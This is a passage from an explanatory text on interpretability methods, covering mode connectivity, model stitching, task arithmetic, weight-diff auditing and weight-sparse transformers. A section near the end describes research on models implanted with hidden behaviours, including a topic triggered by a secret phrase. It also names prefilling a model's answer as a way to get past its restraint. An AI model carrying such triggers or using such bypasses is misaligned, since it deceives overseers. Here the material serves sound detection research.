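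Models fine-tuned from the same starting weights avoid much of this difficulty because their units usually stay in the same order. Researchers can often average these models without aligning the units first. A barrier between two such models is more interesting because a difference in unit order is less likely to explain it.

### Fine-tuned models that learned different shortcuts

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found barriers of this kind between copies of BERT, an early language model from Google. They studied 100 copies that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights and were trained on the same examples, but they differed in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the last layer, which gives the answer.

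"The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat." A model that only checks whether two sentences share their words would label both as implied. To detect this shortcut, Juneja and colleagues used sentence pairs in which the words match but the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

Juneja and colleagues measured the loss at ten equal steps along the line between every pair of models, using 512 ordinary examples. A barrier measured over the whole line can miss a bump if the loss first falls. Suppose the loss starts at 1.0, drops to 0.2, rises to 0.8, drops to 0.2 again and ends at 1.0. It never exceeds the losses at the ends, so the barrier is 0 despite the bump in the middle. They therefore used the **convexity gap**, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line. In this example it is 0.6.

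They then had a clustering program sort the models into two groups using only these gaps. It did not have access to the trick pairs, but the groups scored very differently on them:

| | Larger group (88 models) | Smaller group (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on ordinary pairs | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| Average accuracy on trick pairs with matching words | 30.1% | 9.6% |

None of the 12 models in the smaller group scored above about 16% on the trick pairs. The larger group did better, but its average was still well below the 50% expected from guessing. Its models also tended to use a different shortcut, treating a sentence as implying any complete clause inside it. By that rule, "If it rains, the match stops" would imply "It rains." Models that avoided this mistake were more often in the smaller group. Juneja and colleagues suspect that these models avoided it only because they hadn't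 learned enough grammar to recognise a clause.

This result does well on the **range** test because barriers on ordinary sentences predicted how models would behave on unusual ones. The evidence from two other tasks is weaker. Among 100 models trained to recognise duplicate questions, the groups' scores on reworded questions differed by only 1.2 points out of 100. Scores on ordinary questions separated the groups more clearly, so the groups may differ mainly in general quality. Among 48 models trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical, a single model accounted for all the large gaps. It also scored highest on sentences from unfamiliar sources, but one model can't establish a pattern.

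Juneja and colleagues also checked whether the models in the smaller group just needed more training. In the duplicate-question task, models near the boundary between the groups sometimes drifted towards the larger group, while models near the middle of either group became more settled there. A researcher might therefore be able to predict early in training which shortcut a model will end up with. Such a predictor would count towards the **use** test, but Juneja and colleagues didn't build one.

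Two other findings from the same paper make the barriers harder to interpret. The ordinary distance between two models' weights separated the groups about as well as the convexity gap did, and measuring it doesn't require merging the models. When the experiment was repeated with RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but longer pretraining, the fine-tuned copies had barriers of a similar size but formed no clear groups, so a barrier between two models does not always come with an obvious difference in behaviour.

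### Models that rely on different cues

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) planted a shortcut themselves, whereas Juneja and colleagues had to infer afterwards which shortcuts their models had learned. They added a 3-by-3-pixel box to pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. The position of the box indicated the class, so a network could classify a picture correctly without recognising the object in it.

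This let them test the networks by removing the box, moving it to a random position, or keeping it and replacing the picture. A network that relies on the box fails when the box moves, while one that relies on the object fails when the picture changes. Lubana and colleagues call two models **mechanistically similar** if the same set of changes leaves both models' losses unaffected. Their definition concerns which cues the models use, so two mechanistically similar models could still compute their outputs through different steps.

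They compared networks trained on pictures with boxes and networks trained on pictures without them. The straight line between such networks had a barrier, even after the researchers reordered the units by activation matching. But they could easily find a curved path of low loss:

(1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ_M + t²θ_B

Here θ_M is a third set of weights, which they trained to keep the loss low along the curve.

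Low-loss curves are poor evidence of similarity because they always exist between large enough networks. Suppose we give network A from the earlier example a spare unit. The spare can copy the first unit and gradually replace it, which leaves the first unit free to change. The first unit can then replace the second in the same way, and the second can replace the spare. This swaps the two original units, and the network computes x throughout. A straight line doesn't allow such detours, so the barrier along it can provide information that the barrier along a curve can't.

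Lubana and colleagues also took networks trained on pictures with boxes and fine-tuned them on pictures without boxes. With small or medium training steps, the network usually stayed linearly connected to its original version and kept relying on the box. With large steps, a barrier appeared between the two versions and the network stopped relying on the box. Small steps also led to a barrier when every picture in the first round of training had a box. In that case, the network had learned nothing about the objects and had to start using new cues.

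This suggested connectivity-based fine-tuning, a way to remove a shortcut. Its loss has three parts. The first rewards correct answers on clean pictures. The second pushes the loss up to a set level at points between the new network and the old one, which creates a barrier. The third makes the network's activations for each class similar with and without the box. The table gives accuracies for networks trained first on pictures of which 60% had boxes, and then on 2,500 clean ones.

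| Pictures in the test | Ordinary fine-tuning, small steps | Connectivity-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the usual place for its class | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random place | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Usual box, but with a different picture | 90.1% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network does well on clean pictures, but adding a box in a random place ruins its performance. When the box and the picture indicate different answers, the network gives the box's answer 90% of the time. The new method removes this dependence and lowers accuracy on clean pictures by less than two points. It works less well in a harder version with 100 classes. When 90% of the original training pictures had boxes, the network still follows the box over the picture 46% of the time.

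This is strong evidence on the **intervention** and **use** tests, since the researchers changed which cues a network relies on by using an idea about barriers, then checked the change directly. But they can't credit the barrier alone, because the third part of the loss directly rewards the network for ignoring the box, and Lubana and colleagues found that both additions were important. The barrier helps push the network away from its old solution, and the third part helps determine which new solution it finds.

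### Does a barrier imply different mechanisms?

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that a barrier between two trained models means they use different mechanisms, once the network's symmetries are accounted for. They prove this for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data, and support it with experiments for larger networks. The conjecture doesn't cover the example with swapped units, where the two networks have a barrier of 1 but use the same mechanism, because the swap is one of those symmetries.

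It is hard to know whether one has accounted for all the symmetries. An algorithm may fail to find a reordering that exists, or the relevant symmetry may not be a reordering. Lubana and colleagues think that symmetries other than reordering are unlikely to matter much for networks trained in the usual way, but they tested image classifiers, and transformers have more symmetries. Juneja and colleagues tried to align the units within BERT's attention heads and found that the existing order already matched best. They concluded that the two groups are probably separate, but acknowledged that they might have missed some reordering.

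The modular-addition networks may be another exception. Two of them can use waves of different frequencies and both answer every sum correctly. No change to the inputs would distinguish them, so they count as mechanistically similar under Lubana and colleagues' definition. However, reordering units can't turn waves of one frequency into waves of another, so the average of the two networks would probably fail. Such a barrier would reflect a real difference in the weights, but that difference doesn't matter if we only want to know that both networks add by combining waves.

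### Does the absence of a barrier imply the same mechanism?

This inference is weaker still. The hospital network from earlier is correct on every record whenever its weights for the fever and the drug add up to 1. Suppose one training run ends with weights (1, 0) and uses only the fever, while another ends with (0, 1) and uses only the drug. The weights between them are (1 − t, t), which also add up to 1, so there is no barrier. But the two trained networks disagree about any patient who has a fever and hasn't received the drug.

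There is never a barrier between two linear models under squared error, whatever they have learned. Their loss is a convex function of the weights, so between the two models it never rises above the straight line joining their losses. Lubana and colleagues recognise this exception, and their analysis of a simplified case suggests that the exception requires the two cues to be similarly complex.

Fine-tuned networks can behave a little like linear models. Khan and colleagues cite evidence that interpolating between the weights of models fine-tuned from the same start also approximately interpolates between their activations, even when the models were trained for different tasks. So the lack of a loss barrier between two such models may mean only that neither has moved far from their shared starting weights.

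Juneja and colleagues' experiments with another training method also count against the inference. They trained BERT's last layer by itself before fine-tuning the whole network. This greatly reduced the barriers between the resulting models, and the clear groups disappeared. But the range of scores on the trick pairs shifted only slightly, so the models still differed in how they handled those pairs.

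A researcher could make the test stricter by also measuring the loss along the line on altered inputs. Lubana and colleagues call two models **mechanistically connected** only if the loss stays low for every type of alteration. But a researcher who has suitable altered inputs can run both models on them without merging anything, and in the hospital example a single invented patient is enough.

Barriers are therefore most useful when nobody knows yet which inputs to alter. Juneja and colleagues could sort their models into groups without the trick pairs and then look for what distinguished the groups. Used this way, a barrier is a reason to look for a difference between two models, but explaining that difference requires other tests.

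### Merging as a sister of interpretability

Khan and colleagues make a broader claim in their subtitle, which calls merging "the sister of neural network interpretability". Simple averaging often damages what the original models learned, so researchers try to identify and protect the weights that matter for each task. Khan and colleagues conclude that developing better merging methods amounts to developing ways to help explain networks, because both connect parts of a network to particular behaviours.

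ZipIt!, one of the methods Khan and colleagues describe, merges only those units whose activations are highly correlated and keeps the others separate. The result is a list of what two networks share and what is specific to each. Khan and colleagues suggest applying such methods to several language models that produce toxic text, to find the weights responsible. They also point to task vectors, the differences between fine-tuned and original weights, as a way to change behaviour predictably.

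However, a list of the units that two models share when they produce toxic text would show where the behaviour is located, but we would still have to find out what those units compute to understand how it works. The toxicity study is also only a proposal.

Merging can also improve a model without combining skills. Wang and colleagues point out that averaging two independent sets of weights with equal variance halves the variance, which makes the network less sensitive to small changes in its input. Models fine-tuned from the same start share most of their weights, so averaging them mainly reduces the random part of their fine-tuning, which can raise accuracy even if the models learned the same things.

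*A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (Sigrist and Waldis, 2025) tested whether merged models that behave well also have richer internals. The study used versions of Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion weights. Sigrist and Waldis merged the version trained to follow instructions with one specialised in mathematics, and separately with one specialised in programming, using five methods in each case.

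They measured the models' behaviour with benchmarks in reasoning, mathematics and expert knowledge. They examined the models' internals by training simple classifiers to read linguistic properties, such as the form of a word or the structure of a sentence, from last-layer activations. These classifier tasks, more than 160 in all, test whether the information is present but not whether the model uses it.

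The merged models mostly scored between their two parents on the benchmarks. But their activations sometimes held more information about word forms and sentence structure than either parent's, especially when one parent specialised in mathematics. Across the models, benchmark scores were only weakly related to the linguistic information in the activations. The strongest correlations, for word forms and sentence structure, ranged from 0.14 to 0.33, so even the highest accounts for only about 11% of the variation. The merged model with the best benchmark scores would therefore often not be the one with the most linguistic information.

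Another result from Sigrist and Waldis counts more directly against Khan and colleagues' argument. The two most elaborate methods, which try to resolve conflicts between the parents' weights, did worst on the benchmarks. Plain averaging and a similar method that follows an arc instead of a straight line did better. One would expect the elaborate methods to do better if they had correctly identified which weights matter for which skill. But Sigrist and Waldis warn that performance depends on how each method is configured, and they studied only one family of models and only the last layer. Their results show that successful merging is poor evidence about a model's internals, but don't rule out that some merging methods could help explain networks.

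### Joining the front of one network to the back of another

Averaging tests whole networks at once, so a barrier doesn't show where two networks differ. **Model stitching** can test one layer at a time. The researcher takes the first layers of network A and the last layers of network B, and inserts a small joining layer S between them:

output = B_back(S(A_front(x)))

Researchers freeze A and B and train only S, which is usually linear. If the joined network works about as well as B, A's activations at that point contain what the rest of B needs, in a form S can translate.

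The two small networks that compute x show why the joining layer is necessary. Network A's hidden units produce relu(x) and relu(−x). If we feed these directly into network B's output weights, (−1, 1), the result is −x, with a squared error of 4. A joining layer that swaps the two numbers restores the output to x. Stitching can therefore handle reordered units without a separate alignment step. It can also connect networks of different widths, which simple averaging cannot do.

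*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) applies stitching to the two groups of BERT models that Juneja and colleagues had found. The groups differed mainly in their later layers. A second method, which compares which inputs each model represents as similar, gave the same result. Neither the barriers nor the scores on trick sentences could have located the difference. This narrows down where to look for the shortcut but doesn't show how those later layers compute it.

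Two networks can work when joined even if they rely on different facts. Suppose the front of one hospital network passes on only whether the patient had a fever, and the back of another takes as input whether the patient had the drug. These facts always match in the records, so the joined network makes perfect predictions on them. On the **range** test, it fails when a patient has one without the other.

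The joining layer can also succeed when the front of the network has kept almost nothing about the input. For example, the front might reduce each photograph to a code for its class, such as 1 for "cat" and 0 for everything else. The joining layer can learn to convert each code into the activations that the other network typically has for that class, and the back of that network will then give the right answer, even though its own front may have kept thousands of details that the code leaves out.

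A researcher can check for this with a control that joins such class codes to network B at the same layer. If the codes work as well as network A's activations, the success of the original join shows only that A has separated the classes by that point. The researcher can also run the joined network and network B on altered inputs, such as pictures with the box in the wrong place. If both make the same mistakes, that is better evidence that the two fronts pass on the same cues.

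## What does adding or subtracting weight changes show?

Averaging treats each fine-tuned model as a whole. A researcher can also separate out what fine-tuning changed, by subtracting the starting weights from the fine-tuned ones:

τ = θ_tuned − θ_start

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called this list of differences a **task vector**, and they edited models by adding multiples of it:

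θ_new = θ + λτ

Suppose fine-tuning moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, so its entry in τ is 0.03. Adding τ to the starting model with λ = 1 gives 0.53 again. With λ = −1 the weight becomes 0.47, which moves the model away from what it learned in fine-tuning, and with λ = 2 it becomes 0.56, which doubles the change. Researchers can also add task vectors from several fine-tuning runs. Averaging two models fine-tuned from the same starting model is a special case, since it adds half of each model's task vector to that starting model.

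### Subtracting and adding skills

To make the language model GPT-2 Large less toxic, Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned a copy on offensive online comments, which made the copy more toxic, and then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The table compares this method with several alternatives. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

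| Change to the model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tune on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Subtract the toxic task vector | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Add a random vector of the same size | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tune on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Train to do worse on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |

The random vector changed nothing, so the direction of the change matters, not just its size. This is a useful but not strict **control** test, because the toxic vector also contains whatever the model learned about writing online comments in general. Subtracting a vector trained on polite comments would have shown how much that contributed.

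Subtraction also worked on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Across eight tasks, such as reading house numbers and recognising traffic signs, subtracting a task's vector lowered the largest model's accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0% on average. Its accuracy on ImageNet, a general collection of photographs, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

Adding the vectors of two tasks gave a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised ones. With all eight vectors, the best model kept 91.2%. Ilharco and colleagues also built vectors for tasks that had no labelled examples:

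τ(Yelp sentiment) ≈ τ(Amazon sentiment) + τ(Yelp text) − τ(Amazon text)

The first vector on the right comes from learning to tell positive Amazon reviews from negative ones. The other two come from learning to predict the text of reviews, which requires no labels. Combining the three vectors raised a small language model's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 88.6% to 89.9%, about half of the gain from training on labelled Yelp reviews. A large model gained only 0.1 points.

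Most pairs of vectors were nearly perpendicular, but those for digit-reading tasks pointed in somewhat similar directions, as did those for two sets of satellite images. A researcher could use this similarity to guess which tasks draw on related skills, though it wouldn't show what those skills are.

### When two changes add up

It isn't obvious that adding weight changes should combine their effects. Consider a network with two weights that computes

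f(x) = a·b·x

and starts at a = b = 1, so that its output is x. Raising a to 2 gives 2x, and so does raising b to 2. Each change adds x to the output, so simple addition predicts 3x if we make both. The network actually outputs 4x. The extra x is the **interaction** between the changes, which we can calculate from four versions of the model:

I(x) = f(θ + τ_A + τ_B) − f(θ + τ_A) − f(θ + τ_B) + f(θ)

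Here the interaction is 4x − 2x − 2x + x = x. For a network that computes ax + bx, the four outputs are 4x, 3x, 3x and 2x, and the interaction is zero. The results differ because the signal passes through both weights in sequence in the first network, but through only one weight on each path in the second. When adding two weight changes fails, the failure can therefore show that two skills share parts of a network, which testing each skill separately could not.

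But whether two changes interact depends on how we measure the output. If we take the logarithm of the first network's output for a positive x, each change adds log 2 and both together add log 4, which equals 2 log 2, so the interaction disappears. Changes to a language model can likewise interact when we measure its probabilities but not its raw scores, or the reverse, so we need to specify which one we measured when we claim an interaction.

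Interactions also depend on the size of the changes. If we raise a and b by 0.1 each, the output is 1.21x, close to the 1.2x we would predict by adding the two effects. If both changes are ten times larger, the interaction is a hundred times larger.

This suggests a simple explanation for why task arithmetic works. Perhaps fine-tuning moves the weights so little that interactions hardly matter. *Model Merging* describes the extreme case, in which fine-tuning is a single step of gradient descent. Each task vector is then −η∇L, where L is the task's loss and η is the step size, and adding two of them gives

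−η∇L_A − η∇L_B = −η∇(L_A + L_B)

Training on both tasks at once would have taken exactly this step. Real fine-tuning takes many steps, and the match becomes less exact with each one.

### Separate directions for separate inputs

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this explanation on CLIP. They replaced the model with its linear approximation,

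f(x; θ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ) + τ·∇f(x; θ)

which leaves out all interactions between weights. If small changes explained task arithmetic, the approximation should do as well as the real model. After they added all eight task vectors, the smallest real model averaged 71.4%, up from 48.4% before the addition, but its linear approximation reached only 57.1%.

They propose instead that different directions in the space of weights govern different inputs, a property they call **weight disentanglement**. A two-weight network again shows the idea:

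f(x₁, x₂) = a²x₁ + b²x₂

Suppose that x₂ is always zero in task A, and x₁ is always zero in task B. Raising a from 1 to 2 then multiplies the output on task A by 4 and doesn't affect task B, whatever happens to b. The changes to a and b combine perfectly even though the linear approximation is wrong about each of them, predicting a factor of 3 instead of 4.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues point out that this property is equivalent to successful task arithmetic, so it is more a precise description than an explanation. But the description led to a measurement of how often a model edited with two vectors answered differently from the model edited only with the vector for the task being tested. Disagreements were rare near the starting weights and became more common once λ exceeded 1.

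To find out where the property comes from, they also trained the smallest model on each task from random weights instead of pretrained ones. It averaged 48.5% on single tasks. Adding the eight vectors gave 5.5%, about the same as the untrained network. They conclude that pretraining organises the weights so that different tasks use different directions. That may be right, but training from scratch probably also moves the weights much further, which would increase interactions in any case.

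The idea passes the **use** test in one respect. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that tasks interfered less with each other in linear approximations, so they fine-tuned the linear approximation directly. Adding the eight new vectors gave an average accuracy of 76.5%, up from 71.4% with the original vectors.

*On the Emergence of Cross-Task Linearity in the Pretraining-Finetuning Paradigm* (2024) reports that the combined model's internal features are approximately the sum of the features of two models with one task vector each. The paper notes that it is still unclear why adding features produces a model that can do both tasks.

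### Finding behaviour that ordinary tests miss

More recent work uses weight changes to find out what a model has learned. In *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger fine-tuned one copy of a model to show a behaviour, such as flattering users, and another copy to show its opposite. Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's removes much of what both runs taught, which addresses the weakness in the toxicity experiment. Changing the weights often carried over better to situations unlike the training examples than activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's activations while it runs. They also found preliminary signs that comparing a training run's weight change with a direction for "evil" behaviour can help detect whether the run makes a model broadly harmful.

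Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* applies a similar idea to a model's outputs. At each word fragment, the method takes the raw scores from before and after some training and exaggerates the difference:

amplified = after + α(after − before)

If the scores changed linearly with the weights, amplification would be the same as adding the task vector with λ = 1 + α. Suppose training raises the probability of a word from 0.01% to 0.1%. With α = 1, amplification multiplies that probability by about ten again, to roughly 1%.

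Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The model then occasionally gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including one about an unhappy marriage. It gave a harmful answer to that question about once in 10,000 tries with ordinary sampling and about once in 30 with amplification. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples, or about 90 amplified ones, to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer.

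In another experiment, amplifying weight changes revealed an effect of training before ordinary testing did. The experiment followed a small model called OLMo 2 through a round of reinforcement learning. After 5% of the round, the model refused a certain harmful request in all 50,000 ordinary samples, but the amplified version complied once in 25 tries. By the end of the round, the model complied once in 100 tries without amplification.

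Goodfire warns that amplification overestimates how common a behaviour is, so it can't be used to measure frequency. Amplifying a model trained only on good advice would be a further control, since a large α might produce strange answers after any training. The method also doesn't show why training on bad medical advice affects answers about marriage.

Other researchers look for the behaviour in the weight change itself. One can write the change in any table of weights as a sum of simple parts, σuvᵀ, of which the largest often matter most. When activations h arrive, such a part adds

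σ(v·h)u

to the output, so v determines which activations trigger the change and u determines what it adds. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, examined the largest parts in versions of OLMo, Llama and Qwen that companies and institutes had trained to follow instructions. They found signs of training on mathematics, emoji, Chinese ideological content and, unexpectedly, prompts for the image generator Midjourney. To their knowledge, nobody had documented these priorities. They traced relevant examples in OLMo's training data, which are public. This is inspection of a difference between models, but *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviours using Model Diffing* turns it into an operation by keeping only the largest part of each table's change, which isolates behaviours that researchers had implanted.

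A model can learn to describe its own weight change. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to mention a certain topic after a secret phrase. They then trained a small add-on that lets a changed model report the topic when asked. Using the add-on worked much better than asking the model directly or looking for clues in its answers to 20 ordinary questions. It worked about as well as adding the secret phrase to those questions, though an auditor wouldn't normally know the phrase.

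*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) has the best-matched controls, comparing models that have a hidden behaviour with models that differ only in lacking it. The researchers fine-tuned a limited share of each model's weights to bring out the suspected behaviour. This could distinguish the two kinds of model, but a common way to get past a model's restraint, writing the start of its answer for it, could not. When the researchers fine-tuned too many weights, the two kinds became indistinguishable.

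However, in most of these experiments, researchers planted the behaviour with narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than ordinary training does. Simple alternatives can also be competitive. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a method based on an ordinary language model described differences between models about as well as one based on sparse autoencoders. *Diff Mining* (2026) detects hidden training objectives from small shifts in the models' scores, even on unrelated text, without changing any weights.

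### Control without understanding

Researchers could make GPT-2 less toxic by subtracting a task vector, without knowing how the model produces toxic text. The task vector has hundreds of millions of entries, and most of them may not matter individually. Khan and colleagues describe DARE, a method that can sometimes discard 90% to 99% of a fine-tuned model's weight changes without hurting its performance. So the **use** test is too easy to pass if it counts any new way to change a model's behaviour.

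In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a successful edit shows where a model stores a fact. They used 652 facts known to GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, and located each one by causal tracing. For example, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 92% as the completion of a sentence about the city where the Space Needle stands. Adding random noise to the words "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.1%. The researchers then restore the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time. Causal tracing locates the fact in the layers where this brings "Seattle" back.

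They also edited each fact at nine different layers with ROME, a method that makes a simple change to one table of weights. An edit might change the model's answer about where a Madrid university is located to Sweden. The tracing results barely helped predict how well an edit would work. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. If facts were best edited where they are stored, edits should have worked better at layers with strong tracing effects.

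Part of the reason may be that ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. However, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation, even when Hase and colleagues tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. They studied only short factual sentences and fairly small models.

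The network a·b·x shows how such a result is possible. Suppose training doubles the output by raising a from 1 to 2. Halving b restores the original output, although b had nothing to do with the change. When a signal passes through many parts in turn, we can override it at any of them. Hase and colleagues suggest something similar happens in GPT-J, and conclude that tracing can correctly show where a model carries a fact without showing the best place to change it.

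This weakens Khan and colleagues' case that better ways to alter weights will help explain networks, because a successful alteration doesn't confirm a claim about location. Phillip Guo and co-workers partly answered this objection in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024). They edited the components that look up facts, which researchers had identified by studying how recall works. These edits held up better when questions were reformatted, and were harder to undo with further training, than edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output. Knowing the mechanism may therefore help little with making an edit work once, but more with making it last. That would be a better result on the **intervention** test, since researchers could use the mechanism to predict which edits survive.

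### What a task vector is a vector of

A task vector is named after its fine-tuning data, but it contains everything that fine-tuning changed. Goodfire's model was fine-tuned on medical advice and then gave harmful answers about marriage, so its "medical advice" vector would have included that tendency too. Ilharco and colleagues checked for side effects mainly on one general image benchmark and one general text benchmark, which is limited evidence on the **range** test.

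Fine-tuning on the same data can also produce different task vectors. Juneja and colleagues studied 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT. Subtracting BERT's original weights from each copy would give 100 vectors for the same task, but adding some of them would teach a model a different shortcut from adding others. Ilharco and colleagues found that a task vector's direction settles early in fine-tuning, but that finding is about progress within a single run. A claim about the direction for a task would have to hold across separate runs to pass the **repetition** test.

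## What does forcing a model to be simpler show?

A task vector changes what a model does but leaves it as complicated as before. Researchers can also **constrain** a model, which means forcing it to meet a restriction that should make it easier to read. One way is to add a penalty to the loss:

minimise L(θ) + λ·C(θ)

L(θ) is the loss of a model with weights θ. As in the search for readable rules, C measures complexity, and λ sets how strongly it is penalised. The weight decay behind the modular-addition network's waves is such a penalty. The other way to force a model to be simpler is to set a hard limit k and minimise L(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ k. If C counts the non-zero weights, k is the maximum number of weights the model may use.

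Researchers can constrain a model from the start of training or during further training of a finished model. They can also leave a finished model unchanged and look for a way to split its weights into simple parts. With all of these methods, the constrained model may work differently, so what we learn from it may not be true of the original.

### Training a model with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while keeping most of the weights at zero. In an ordinary, dense transformer, nearly every weight is non-zero, so each neuron has thousands of connections. A neuron in a weight-sparse transformer has only a few connections for researchers to check.

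After each training step, the researchers set all but the largest weights in each table, ignoring sign, to zero. Suppose a table may keep two weights, and a step leaves it with 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. These become 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. The next step can still change the zeros, so a zeroed weight can return if it becomes larger than one of the kept weights. The researchers start training with all the weights and gradually lower the limit. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is non-zero.

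Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model in search of the smallest **circuit**, a set of units and connections that can do the task without the rest of the model. Every unit gets an on/off switch, and a program adjusts the switches to reduce the loss on the task plus the size of the circuit. A unit that is off keeps its average value over the training data, so it can't respond to the current text. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

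The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss on ordinary code. Switching off only the circuit made the model much worse at the task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. An early MLP layer detects quotation marks and classifies each as single or double. A later attention head uses the detection signal to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark.

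Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, and a later head detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. But the same number of open brackets gives a lower average in a longer text. Two open brackets give 0.2 among 10 word fragments but only 0.05 among 40, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10.

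Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and that a stray open bracket in a comment would cause the opposite mistake. Both predictions were correct for the whole model, with nothing switched off. This is a strong result on the **intervention** test, because the researchers used the circuit to predict mistakes that nobody had been looking for.

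Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a given total number of weights, allowing fewer non-zero ones makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model wider can improve both, but the researchers have not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

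We may also learn little from a circuit found on one task about what its units do elsewhere. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) therefore test whether single weights have an explanation that holds across the whole training distribution. The second finds that a substantial share of the non-zero weights have one, far more than in dense models. This result helps on the **range** test, at least for familiar kinds of text.

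### When pruning finds the wrong circuit

Pruning can produce a working circuit that the full model doesn't use. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiments with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on two of the three tasks, and results on the third were mixed.

He then ran a good control with a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 units that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 units for a similar loss. The difference in size is somewhat reassuring, but a method meant to show what a model does should not find a small circuit for a task the model doesn't do.

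Drori's most telling experiment used sentences like "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the right pronoun matches the first name. In the examples used for pruning, the two names always differed in gender, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that doesn't match the second name. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% even when both names had the same gender, so it must have used the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those circuits used only the second name and failed on nearly every same-gender sentence. The procedure therefore fails both the **range** and the **repetition** tests, even though every run pruned the same model.

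Some units also changed roles. One unit responded to female names in its circuit but to male names in the full model. In another circuit, an attention head that normally focuses on the name spread its attention evenly over the whole sentence. That circuit still worked because its remaining units carried information only about names.

This evidence doesn't apply directly to the OpenAI circuits. Drori set switched-off units to zero instead of their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but he later suspected that using averages would have given more faithful ones. He blames the pruning method, not sparse training itself. The successful predictions about brackets also suggest that at least one of the OpenAI circuits captured what the full model does.

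### Simplifying a finished model

Training a sparse model from scratch is expensive, so it would be useful to simplify an existing one. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this for attention. They put a gate on every connection through which a position i in the text can receive information from a position j. The gate opens with probability σ(qᵢ·kⱼ), where σ turns the attention score qᵢ·kⱼ into a number between 0 and 1. Further training then solves

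minimise the expected number of open gates, subject to L ≤ τ

Here τ is the highest loss the researchers will accept. In practice, they minimise the number of open gates plus λ(L − τ). They raise λ while the loss L is above τ, which gives accuracy more weight, and lower it while L is below τ, which lets more gates close.

The target loss for GPT-2 was 3.50, compared with its original loss of 3.48. For OLMo, a model with 7 billion weights, the target was 2.29, compared with 2.25. Both models stayed within 0.01 of their targets, so perplexity rose by roughly 2% for GPT-2 and 4% for OLMo. On average, GPT-2 used only 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo used 0.44%.

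The sparse models also had smaller circuits. Accounting for 90% of GPT-2's preference for the right answer when copying a sequence of letters took 61 attention heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse version. Across several tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections. But Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations of what a model does.

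Other constraints remove an operation that makes models hard to analyse. **Layer normalisation**, or LayerNorm, rescales a transformer's list of numbers x before each layer uses it:

LayerNorm(x) = γ·(x − μ)/s + β

μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in the list, and γ and β are learned weights. Suppose one neuron adds 1 to an entry. If s is 2, this contribution shrinks to 0.5. If another part of the model raises s to 4, it shrinks to 0.25. Every part can therefore affect how much every other part counts.

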